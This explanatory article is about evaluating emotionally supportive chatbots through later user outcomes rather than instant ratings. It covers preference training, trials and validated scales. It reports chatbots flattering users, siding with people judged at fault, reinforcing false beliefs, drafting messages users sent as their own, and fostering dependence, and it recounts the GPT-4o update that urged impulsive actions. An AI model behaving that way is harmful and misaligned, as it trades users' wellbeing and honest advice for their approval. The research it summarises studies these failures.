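# Outcome-Based Evaluation of Emotionally Supportive Chatbots

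## Ratings, outcomes and the time between them

An emotionally supportive chatbot is any conversational AI system that people use for comfort, advice on personal troubles, companionship or mental-health help, whether or not its developers built it for that. The term covers therapy apps, companion apps, and general assistants such as ChatGPT when someone tells them about a quarrel. Developers and researchers can judge such a system by instant ratings, which are opinions that users or paid annotators give during a conversation or right after it, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two replies. Outcome-based evaluation instead uses outcome measures, which measure the user's state or behaviour after the conversation.

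Developers use instant ratings to train models as well as to evaluate finished systems. In preference training, they adjust a model to produce replies that people rate higher or choose more often. A thumbs-up reaches developers within seconds and costs almost nothing to collect, but they may wait months to learn whether a user recovered, and usually they never find out.

### How many people use chatbots this way

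Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 UK adults before a trial. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose systems such as ChatGPT were far more common (68%) than products designed for companionship (5%). One reason, according to Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, is that people who already have an assistant open for practical questions can start talking about a private trouble without looking for a mental-health service. They also surveyed 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had turned to AI for support. Most were already in clinical care, and the reason participants gave most often for confiding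 in a chatbot was that they did not want to burden other people.

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support vary considerably with the wording of the question and the group surveyed. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026) reports that one in ten US adults, and one in five of those under 30, said in February 2026 that they used chatbots for this purpose. A poll for the health-policy organisation KFF, which began a week later, asked about "mental health information or advice" in the past year and found a figure of 16% (SSRS, *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*, 2026). *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports nearly a third, but only among adults who use generative AI.

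Counting conversations instead of people gives a much smaller number. Anthropic classed 2.9% of conversations with its assistant Claude as emotional support, advice or companionship, a figure that *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites alongside the surveys. These conversations will therefore barely affect a developer's average rating across all traffic, even if many users have one now and then.

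### What "it helped" can mean

A report that a chatbot helped may mean only that the user liked a reply, finding it kind, clever or better than another. It may mean that the user's mood improved just after the chat, which is a change in the person but may not last until the next day. It may also mean a lasting change, such as fewer symptoms of depression a month later. The strongest claim is that the chatbot caused the change, so the person would have been worse off without it. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others, and people easily confuse them.

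A single questionnaire can include both ratings and outcomes. In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of the team work. They asked users how far they agreed that "Ash and I are working towards mutually agreed upon goals", which is a judgement of the chatbot. They also asked users on how many of the past seven days they had left home. The answer describes the user's life, and even someone who had never opened the app could give one.

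### One night after a break-up

In an invented case, Ines cannot sleep eleven days after her partner moved out. At one in the morning she writes to the assistant she uses for work emails that she was a fool to trust him. The assistant shows her two replies and asks her to choose one. In the first, it tells her that she did nothing wrong, that he treated her badly, and that she can come back and talk at any hour. In the second, which is kind but shorter, it asks whether anyone close to her knows how she is and suggests that she ring her sister in the morning.

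The user picks the warmer reply within seconds and gives it a thumbs-up. If a researcher asked her to rate her mood a few minutes later, she might put it at 5 out of 10, up from 2 when she began. Over the next few days, the researcher could find out whether she had contacted a friend or her sister. She hasn't, because she talked everything through with the chatbot at night and feels less need to talk during the day. After six weeks, she fills in the PHQ-9, which has nine questions about symptoms of depression and is scored from 0 to 27. It is a validated scale, meaning a fixed questionnaire that researchers have tested to see how reliable it is and what its scores mean. Her score has dropped from 15 to 9. After six months, she may be sleeping well, seeing friends and hardly using the chatbot, or she may be writing to it every night and dreading the evenings when the service is down.

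The thumbs-up, the mood rating and the depression score all look good, the missing phone call looks bad, and the last record could be good or bad. Suppose Ines had seen only the shorter reply. She might have given it a thumbs-down, gone to bed as miserable as before, and rung her sister the next day out of annoyance. At six weeks her PHQ-9 score might again be 9, and at six months she might be better off. But a warm reply at one in the morning could just as well give someone the calm to make the call. The early records do not determine the later ones, so the later outcomes have to be measured.

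Evaluators would have less need to measure late outcomes if an early measurement reliably predicted them. Researchers call an early measurement a surrogate only after they have shown that it predicts the outcome it replaces. Nobody has shown this for the tests that experts now run on general-purpose chatbots. Most of these tests score replies to written cases or simulated users, and Varadarajan and colleagues write that none has been shown to predict safety or outcomes among real users at high risk.

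### What time does on its own

Ines's six-point drop on the PHQ-9 is almost no evidence that the chatbot helped, because people also get over break-ups without one. To learn what the chatbot added, researchers need to compare its users with people in the same position who did not use it. The most reliable way to do this is a randomised controlled trial (RCT), which assigns people to conditions by chance, so that the groups differ systematically only in what they were assigned. The control group does not get the treatment under test. Its members may get nothing, a place on a waiting list, or a plausible alternative activity such as writing a diary. A group given an alternative activity is called an active control.

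*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a real trial in a situation close to Ines's. People who had one session with a chatbot scored 9.84 points lower on a measure of break-up distress a month later, but the control group's scores also fell by 7.26 points over the same month. About three quarters of the improvement therefore occurred without the chatbot, leaving a difference of 2.58 points between the groups.

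Whether 2.58 points is a lot depends on how widely people's scores vary. Researchers therefore divide the difference between group averages by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of that spread, to get an effect size they can compare across questionnaires. Here the SD of individual changes was about 9.8 points, so the effect size is 2.58 divided by 9.8, or 0.26. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.26 puts the average chatbot user ahead of about 60% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The benefit is modest, and the evidence is limited because it comes from an exploratory analysis of the 173 people who answered at one month, but the result is still far more informative than the 9.84.

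Depressive symptoms often improve without the treatment being tested. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* (Tong, Ho and colleagues, 2023) pooled the control groups of 107 trials of digital treatments for depression, with 11,803 people. Their symptoms fell by 0.36 standard deviations (SD) within eight weeks and by 0.55 SD between nine and 24 weeks. Some of these people received ordinary care or information leaflets, so time alone does not explain all of the improvement, but even those on waiting lists improved by 0.29 SD in the short term. Tong and colleagues note that scores can also change because of attention and the expectation of getting better, spontaneous remission, unrelated events, and regression to the mean.

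Regression to the mean can make a group's average score improve even when nobody's depression has changed. Suppose there are 300 people whose depression stays the same. A hundred of them usually score 4 on a questionnaire, a hundred score 8 and a hundred score 12. On any given day, each person is equally likely to score 4 points above or 4 points below their usual score. Researchers test everyone once and admit those who score 10 or more. On average, they admit 50 people who usually score 8 but scored 12 that day, and 50 who usually score 12 but scored 16. The average score at entry is 14. A month later, good and bad days are equally common among these hundred people, so their average falls to 10.

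The group has improved by 4 points, or nearly 0.8 of the standard deviation among all 300 people, which is a large effect by convention. The 200 people whom the researchers turned away would seem to get worse, with their average rising from 5 to 7.

*Regression to the mean* (2005), a methods paper for epidemiologists, explains that the distortion grows when the measurement is noisier and when researchers follow up only people they selected for their first score. Chatbot users also select themselves. Ines wrote on a bad night, and most of her nights were going to be better. The remedy is to select people first and then randomly divide them into groups, as Cambridge Blog's *The mean side of the force* (2022) explains for blood-pressure trials. Scores in both groups in the example would then fall by about 4 points, leaving a difference of about zero between them.

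Something similar happens with real patients. *Minimal clinically important difference on the Beck Depression Inventory* compares patients' scores on a depression questionnaire with their own reports of how they felt. In two of its three studies, the scores of people who said they felt "the same" had dropped by an average of 6.4 points, or 16%.

An earlier study of Ash, *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), followed 299 adults who had each scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or on the GAD-7, a similar scale for anxiety. After ten weeks their depression scores had fallen by 0.93 SD. There was no control group, and Hull and colleagues concede that spontaneous remission or placebo effects may explain some of the change. They add that the improvement is larger than control groups and placebos typically produce. This makes it less likely that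 Ash had no effect, but the participants in those other studies joined in different ways and at different times, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement was due to Ash.

### Who uses the chatbot, and who keeps answering

Comparing users with non-users is easier than running a trial, but the two groups may differ in other ways that affect the outcome. HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) describes a survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24. Those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice in the past month were 2.2 times as likely as the others to have clinically significant symptoms of depression. Chatbots may have made some of them worse, but it is at least as plausible that people who were already distressed went looking for help. Earlier distress would then be a confounder, a third factor that influences both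 chatbot use and the outcome and so creates or hides an association between them. Confounding can also make a chatbot seem more helpful than it is. The recent users were 50% more likely to have asked friends for advice, and if people who reach out tend to recover sooner, improvement that came from friends may be attributed to the chatbot.

Random assignment removes confounding at the start of a trial, but people then leave. Attrition is the loss of participants before the final measurement, and it is differential when the groups lose different numbers or kinds of people. A trial might put 100 people in each group and test a chatbot that has no effect. If the 20 unhappiest people in the chatbot group stop replying while everyone in the control group stays, the chatbot group will finish with the better average. Attrition can also bias studies without a control group. Van Swearingen and colleagues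 analysed the 1,284 users who answered both at the start and in week 4, so a user who found Ash useless and deleted it in week 2 had little chance of being included in the results.

Trial analysts partly guard against bias from people quitting by using intention-to-treat analysis, which compares people by the group they were assigned to, whatever they then did. Someone who abandons the chatbot after a day still counts as part of the chatbot group. However, outcome data are still missing for people who stop responding.

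### Five methods

Researchers have five main ways of finding out what happened to Ines, and they often combine them. Besides using validated scales, they can send her a follow-up survey days, weeks or months after a conversation or a period of use. They can ask her short questions repeatedly during daily life, which psychologists call ecological momentary assessment (EMA) or experience sampling. In a trial, they can set a clinical endpoint, the result they choose in advance to judge the treatment by. They can also use a behavioural proxy, something she does that they take to indicate wellbeing, such as meeting friends. The methods overlap because a follow-up survey may contain the PHQ-9, and a change on the PHQ-9 may be a trial's clinical endpoint.

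| Method | What it records | When | Who records it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological momentary assessment | Mood, company or activity at that moment | Up to several times a day, for days or weeks | The user, when the phone prompts |
| Behavioural proxy | Acts such as meeting friends, sleeping or missing work | Hours to months after a chat | A phone, a wearable or an official register; sometimes the user |
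| Follow-up survey | The user's account of what has happened since | Days, weeks or months after a chat | The user |
| Validated scale | Symptoms, loneliness or dependence, as a score | Before use, and again weeks or months later | The user, sometimes an interviewer |
| Clinical endpoint | Change in symptoms, remission or a harmful event | On dates fixed in the trial plan, usually after weeks or months | The research team, from scales, interviews or medical records |

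## What instant ratings capture and what they miss

Developers train chat models on more than ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and two research groups, mentions other material, such as synthetic examples written to match a statement of how the model should behave. Human feedback still plays a central part, and most of it records people's short-term preferences.

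### From a choice to a trained model

Preference training starts with a model that can already hold a conversation. The model writes two replies to the same message, and a user or paid annotator picks one. When Ines picked the warm reply at one in the morning, she created a record of her message, the reply she chose and the one she didn't. Developers collect large numbers of these records.

They then fit a reward model, also called a preference model, which reads a message and a reply and produces a single number, the reply's score. The usual way to fit it relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If reply A has score *a* and reply B has score *b*, the probability that a person picks A is

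P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where e is about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Suppose the reward model gives the warm reply 1.5 and the shorter one 0.5. Then b − a is −1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1 / 1.37, or 0.73. The formula predicts that 73 people in 100 would pick the warm reply. If 80 in 100 actually pick it, the fitting procedure widens the gap between the scores from 1 to about 1.39, where the formula gives 0.80. Few messages ever come up twice, so the reward model has to pick up features that many chosen replies share. It can then score replies that nobody has rated.

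In the last step, the chat model writes replies to new messages and the reward model scores them. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT, whose training combines several reward signals. Some concern whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it.

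Optimisation can make a chat model always give a reply that only a narrow majority prefers. If 55 people in 100 pick the warm reply, its score is only 0.2 higher than the other reply's, but a model trained only to maximise the score would give the warm reply every time. Developers limit this by adding other reward signals and restricting how far training can move the model from its starting point. But they cannot correct for outcomes they never learn about. The developer has no record that Ines did not ring her sister, so that outcome does not lower the warm reply's score.

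### Why developers use ratings anyway

Ratings are quick and cheap to collect, and a rating can apply to a single reply. By the time Ines's PHQ-9 score has fallen by six points, she may have read hundreds of replies, and no one can tell from the score which of them helped. Asking a person to choose between two replies also avoids several of the problems that make outcomes hard to interpret. She compares both on the same night, so natural recovery and regression to the mean can't explain her preference.

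A thumbs-up is less precise than a paired choice because the user has not seen an alternative and may be reacting to the whole conversation. Users still notice many real faults. OpenAI says thumbs data is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI gave users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings a larger role in training GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, by adding a reward signal based on them. The company finished releasing the updated model on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later because it had become noticeably more sycophantic, agreeing with and flattering users too much. By OpenAI's account, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

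Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, looking at their thumbs ratings, their choices between replies and how much they used the model. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company released the update based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

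OpenAI attributes the problem only partly to thumbs data. Its early assessment was that several changes, including some to memory, had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's account doesn't compare the update with the same update trained without the thumbs signal, so it doesn't show how much that signal contributed. OpenAI also monitored user feedback, among other signals, in the two days after the release, when it recognised the problem.

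OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would help with replies that please people at first and annoy them later. But long-term satisfaction is still the user's opinion of the chatbot, and a user can be satisfied for months without being any better off.

### Approval in real conversations

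In an Anthropic study, Sharma and colleagues compared thumbs ratings with signs of harm in more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They used an automated classifier to look for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. In some conversations, for example, Claude declared a user's partner "toxic" or wrote romantic messages that the user seemed to send word for word.

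Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. When the transcript contained signs that the harm had happened, ratings depended on the kind of harm. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average. Approval was well below average among users who had acted against their values or taken on someone else's judgement, and they often expressed regret. One summary of such cases quotes users who had sent messages drafted by Claude and then said "it wasn't me". People can mark a conversation down for a harm they have noticed, but they are unlikely to do so for a false belief they still hold.

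This evidence comes only from people who chose to leave a rating, and the classifier sometimes made mistakes. The comparison also lacks a control, so people who ask Claude to confirm a conspiracy theory may be more generous with thumbs-up than people who ask for help with a spreadsheet, whatever the reply. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within each subject area, which makes that explanation less likely, but they had no data on how the same users would have rated a different reply.

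### Experiments with flattery

Experiments can supply the missing comparison by giving similar people different replies. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how common flattery is. Across 11 models, replies affirmed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than human respondents did. The team also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

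They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model then rated themselves about one point, or 25%, more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the other group did. They were also about half a point, or 10%, less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined conflicts, where willingness to repair the relationship was 28% and 21% lower.

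Participants nonetheless rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. In a preprint of the same title covering two of the experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that quality ratings were about 9% higher for the sycophantic replies in both. Participants apparently did not notice that the model was taking their side, since they judged the two kinds of model equally objective, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*.

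All of these measurements come from a single sitting. The experiments measured whether people were willing to apologise, but not whether they did. Less willingness may not always have been a worse outcome. In the imagined conflicts, a crowd had already judged the person to be at fault, but for the real conflicts the researchers deliberately sought ambiguous situations and heard only one side, so they could not be sure who was at fault.

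*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial of 1,364 US adults. Participants either had no chats or had 12 conversations with a version of GPT-4o that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. The researchers chose situations in which the user's plan was questionable, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical agreement could do harm.

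After each session, people who used the agreeing version felt more understood than those who used the neutral one, found the conversation more helpful and said it had made them feel better. But over the three weeks, they were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD). They also came closer to treating the AI as equal to friends and family as a source of advice.

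Most of the other outcomes showed no clear difference. People who used the agreeing version spent as much time with others as people who used the neutral one, felt about as well understood by them, and were no less open to being wrong. The three versions also did not differ in their effect on emotional wellbeing. Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered social satisfaction only as an exploratory measure, and three of their four main outcomes showed no clear effect, so the social satisfaction finding needs replication before anyone relies on it.

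Another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues may help explain why Ines did not ring her sister. They had 592 people discuss a personal situation once with either the agreeing or the neutral version, then asked them about a friend, partner or relative they would normally turn to. Compared with the neutral group, people who used the agreeing version felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (0.26 SD) and expected that being understood by that friend, partner or relative would take more effort (0.18 SD). These are expectations rather than behaviour, and the three-week trial found no sign that people went on to see less of others.

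The team also let 500 people try all three versions, unlabeled, and choose one to continue with. The agreeing version won 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Based only on these choices and the session ratings, a developer would release the agreeing version, but the three-week results give some reason to doubt that decision.

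### Liking and wanting

People also reward qualities other than flattery in a first conversation. Kirk and colleagues studied what they call relationship-seeking behaviour, in which a chatbot jokes, expresses simulated emotions, claims to have had life experiences, confides in the user and shows an interest in their bond. They varied this behaviour with a steering vector. A language model processes text as lists of numbers called activations, and a steering vector is another list that researchers add to the activations to push the replies towards a trait.

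The team trained the vector on about 16,000 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair seeking a relationship and the other avoiding it. They then applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, multiplying it by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 to make five versions. These ranged from cold and formal at −1 to very warm at 1, with the model unchanged at 0. In simulated tests, users could cancel the effect of written instructions by asking the model to change its manner, but they could not cancel the vector's effect this way.

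The 2,028 adults in the main trial were to talk to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, and to use a model that did or did not remember earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 people had one session, then answered a survey about a month later. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones in the main trial.

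| What participants reported | When | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | After each chat | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| How likeable it was | After each chat | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | After each chat | +0.2 points, no clear difference |
| Sadness that the week's chats were over | Weekly | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | After four weeks | +5.8 points |
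| Emotional health | After four weeks | 0.00 SD |
| Social health | After four weeks | +0.04 SD, no clear difference |

The average engagingness rating doesn't show that the warm versions' lead shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. Ratings from a first conversation therefore overstated the later advantage almost threefold. Appeal peaked at moderate warmth and was lower for the warmest version.

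By contrast, sadness at the end of the week's conversations, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster for the warmer ones, even as people felt less understood by the AI. To explain this, the team draws on addiction research, which distinguishes liking, the pleasure a person gets from an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but people can come to want something more while enjoying it less.

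By this measure, 23% of participants showed falling liking and rising wanting. The team estimates that for every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would show the pattern. But the researchers sorted people only by the direction of the two trends, so very small changes counted. They also measured wanting with a single question about sadness, and most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. The rise may therefore reflect sadness that a daily conversation was ending rather than dependence on it.

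Kirk and colleagues therefore added a behavioural test. At the end, participants could say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately for the same pay. 44% said goodbye, even though it took extra time. The odds of this were about twice as high as after a single session, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials. The warm versions as a group did not lead to significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones, because people were also fairly likely to say goodbye to the coldest version, some perhaps just to be polite.

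This attachment did not come with better health. The researchers measured depression and anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact on four validated scales before and after the month, and combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. The 95% confidence interval for warmth's effect on emotional health, a range of effects compatible with the data, ran from −0.05 to 0.05 SD. This leaves little room for an average benefit or harm over four weeks, although a few people could still have gained or lost a lot. Conversations with the warm versions left people in a slightly better mood than those with the cold ones, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this advantage also shrank over the month.

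People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy (−0.06 SD). They were no worse off than people who had only one session, while the policy group was slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations may have taken time from something more useful without doing direct harm, but this explanation again rests on a comparison between the two trials.

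Developers who track how often users return, instead of ratings, may run into a version of the same problem. OpenAI's test of the GPT-4o update included usage patterns, and by that measure a growing desire to come back would look like success whether or not users were benefiting.

### Which question to ask

In two comparisons from Kirk and colleagues' trial, helpfulness ratings were a better guide to later health scores than first impressions of how engaging the AI was. The warm and cold versions got nearly the same helpfulness ratings throughout the month, and the health scores did not favour the warm versions either. Personal conversations scored 2.6 points higher than policy debates for engagingness in the first session, but people rated the personal conversations 4.3 points less helpful over the month, and the health scores also slightly favoured the policy group.

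Two comparisons from one trial are not enough to establish helpfulness ratings as a surrogate for wellbeing, and the flattery experiments are evidence against using them that way. People discussing a personal decision can easily call a chatbot helpful when they mean it was comforting. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, participants found the agreeing version more helpful but ended up no better off on the main measures.

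More specific questions may separate the two meanings. In another experiment by the same team, 391 people rated the agreeing or the neutral version on several kinds of support. The agreeing version scored well above the neutral one on validation and recognition of the person's strengths (0.73 SD) and on understanding and care (0.54 SD). The two versions did not clearly differ on practical advice and new perspectives (0.07 SD). If Ines had been asked separately whether the reply comforted her and whether it gave her a new perspective, her developer would have learned more than from her thumbs-up, but still would not have known how she was doing the following week.

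### How often ratings mislead

These studies show that ratings can diverge from later effects, but not how often they do in ordinary conversations. The researchers reasonably looked where they expected trouble, in quarrels where the user was probably at fault or in questionable plans. Suppose that in 80 of 100 pairs of replies, people prefer the reply that does them more good. A team that studied only the other 20 would find the ratings wrong every time. In a separate sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for false beliefs in fewer than one in a thousand. This was the most common severe risk they found, and rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

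It also matters how far ratings diverge from outcomes. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm versions got higher ratings but did no better or worse on health, so a developer who followed the ratings would have neither improved nor harmed users' health on average. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, the preferred version did slightly worse on one outcome. To estimate how often ratings diverge from outcomes, and by how much, researchers would have to take a broad sample of supportive conversations, vary the replies at random, collect ratings and then follow the same people for weeks.

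Even when raw ratings favour harmful replies, the rest of training may not preserve that preference. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to pick the best reply from increasingly large samples. The share of disempowering replies among those picked stayed roughly level as the samples grew, whereas it should have risen if the reward model favoured them. The prompts were artificial and the automated grader was noisy, but on this test the reward model did not amplify the preference suggested by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It did not reliably steer away from disempowering replies either.

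## Validated scales of wellbeing, loneliness and dependence

Ines's PHQ-9 score fell from 15 to 9 in six weeks. A researcher can interpret that drop only because others have checked whether the questionnaire gives stable scores, and whether those scores reflect depression, change when people recover, and mean the same thing in different groups. A questionnaire can pass these tests with older patients in a clinic and fail them with teenagers, so it matters who took part in them.

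### How researchers validate a scale

Reliability is the extent to which a scale gives the same score when nothing has changed. Researchers often report internal consistency, or how closely answers to different items are correlated, as a number called Cronbach's alpha. They can also measure test–retest reliability by giving people the scale twice within a short time and correlating the two scores. On either measure, perfect reliability would be 1. *The PHQ-9* (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, 2001) tested the new scale on 6,000 patients and found an alpha of 0.89 in general primary care and 0.86 in women's clinics. A clinician put the same questions to 580 of the patients by telephone within 48 hours, and the two scores correlated at 0.84. Alpha alone is weaker evidence, because asking nearly the same question several times also produces a high value.

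A score is valid if it measures what researchers want it to measure. Telephone interviewers who did not know the patients' scores diagnosed major depression in 41 of the 580. Of those 41, 36 had scored 10 or more, a sensitivity of 88%. Of the other patients, 88% had scored below 10, which is the specificity. But major depression was uncommon in these clinics, so only 36 of the 103 patients who scored 10 or more had it. About half of the remaining 67 had a milder depressive disorder, and the rest had none. When a chatbot study describes users who score 10 or more as depressed, some of them probably are not.

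An outcome measure also has to detect recovery. *Monitoring depression treatment outcomes with the patient health questionnaire-9* (2004) followed 434 older patients in a treatment trial. Changes in PHQ-9 scores distinguished patients whom interviewers found still depressed from those who had partly or fully recovered. After three months, the same patients' scores had fallen by 1.3 SD on the PHQ-9 but only 0.9 SD on another depression scale, the SCL-20. A trial that stopped then would have looked more successful with the PHQ-9, although the two scales nearly matched at six months (1.3 and 1.2 SD).

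Researchers also test measurement invariance, which means that equally lonely or depressed people give similar answers whatever their sex, age or language. Without it, a difference between groups may come from how they read the questions. Comparing one person's scores over time also requires invariance. *How (Not) to Measure Loneliness* (Maes, Qualter and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the most common loneliness scales and found only one test of invariance over time for the UCLA Loneliness Scale. Canadian adults completed the scale twice, two weeks apart, and the researchers could not show that the items related to loneliness in the same way both times.

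Chatbots could make changes in loneliness scores harder to interpret. For example, the UCLA Loneliness Scale includes the item "I lack companionship". After months of using a companion app, someone may count the app as companionship and answer differently, even though they spend no more time with other people. Researchers can't tell from the total score whether that person feels less lonely or only interprets the question differently.

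### The main instruments

| Scale | Subject | Items and total score | Period covered | Usual cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | Depression | 9 items, 0–27 | Past two weeks | 5 mild, 10 moderate, 15 moderately severe, 20 severe |
| PHQ-8 | Depression, without the item on suicidal thoughts | 8 items, 0–24 | Past two weeks | 10 |
| PHQ-2 | Low mood and loss of interest | 2 items, 0–6 | Past two weeks | 3 |
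| GAD-7 | Anxiety | 7 items, 0–21 | Past two weeks | 5 mild, 10 moderate, 15 severe |
| WHO-5 | Wellbeing (higher is better) | 5 items, 0–100 | Past two weeks | 50 or below suggests poor wellbeing |
| UCLA Loneliness Scale | Loneliness | 20 items, 20–80 | No fixed period | None agreed |
| ULS-8 | Loneliness | 8 items, 8–32 | No fixed period | None agreed |

The nine PHQ-9 items match the nine symptoms that psychiatrists use to diagnose major depression. People answer each item with "not at all" (0), "several days" (1), "more than half the days" (2) or "nearly every day" (3). Kroenke and colleagues chose the cut-offs of 5, 10, 15 and 20 partly because clinicians could easily remember them. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* cites an analysis of 44,503 people in which the cut-off of 10 had a sensitivity and specificity of 85% each.

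The best PHQ-9 cut-off varies between groups. It was 8 in *PHQ-9 and PHQ-2 for Screening Depression in Chinese Rural Elderly* and 14 among Spanish patients in *Utility of the PHQ-9 to identify major depressive disorder in adult patients*. It was 5 among neurology patients in *The validity and reliability of the PHQ-9 on screening of depression*, where a cut-off of 10 missed nearly half of those with depression. Some of this variation is due to chance, because each team chose the cut-off that worked best in its own sample. The variation still makes it hard to compare the share of users scoring above 10 between countries or kinds of patient.

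Researchers often choose the PHQ-8 when nobody would be available to respond quickly to a report of suicidal thoughts. This avoids leaving a disclosure unanswered, but researchers then cannot tell whether such thoughts became more or less common. The PHQ-2 takes seconds to complete and is useful for screening, but it has only seven possible scores, so it is a coarse measure of change.

The GAD-7 has the same four answer options as the PHQ-9. The World Health Organization's WHO-5 consists of positive statements about feeling cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life. People rate each from 0 ("at no time") to 5 ("all of the time"), and researchers multiply the sum by four. Because its items describe wellbeing instead of illness, the WHO-5 can register improvement in someone who started with few symptoms, whereas a person who starts at 1 on the PHQ-9 can improve by only one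 point.

On the UCLA scale, people rate how often they have experiences such as feeling left out, from "never" to "often". According to Maes and colleagues, its average alpha is 0.87 and its average test–retest correlation over one to four weeks is 0.83. They judged that two of the 20 items do not measure loneliness, including "I am an outgoing person". That item is also in the Chinese eight-item version that *Health and wellbeing outcomes associated with loneliness for people with disability* describes. Another short version has three items, on lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated. Two studies can therefore both report a UCLA score even though they asked different questions.

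### Why a two-week window hides a single night

Suppose Ines slept badly on 11 of the 14 nights before she wrote to the chatbot, then slept well after the conversation. The next day, the two-week window has moved forward by one night and still includes 10 or 11 bad nights, so her answer about sleep should stay the same even if the chatbot helped her sleep. If her score dropped overnight, it would most likely be because she felt better that morning and remembered the two weeks more favourably.

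The PHQ-9 covers the previous two weeks, so if a user completes it a week after a conversation, half of that period came before the conversation. If she completes it after two weeks, the whole period comes afterwards, but by then she may have had ten more chats, a visit from her sister and a bad week at work. With a suitable comparison group, the scale can measure the effect of a period of use, but it cannot isolate the effect of one conversation. Researchers could change the wording to "since yesterday", but they would have to test the new version because the published reliability and cut-offs apply to the old one.

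### Scales of dependence on chatbots

Scales of dependence on chatbots are much newer, and researchers do not agree on what they should measure. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, describes scales based on addiction, which cover loss of control, withdrawal and harm. Other scales measure emotional attachment or the habit of handing over tasks and decisions. Yan argues that researchers should speak of dependence only when people have lost some control over their use or are harmed by it. Someone can use a chatbot every day, or feel attached to it, without losing control or being harmed.

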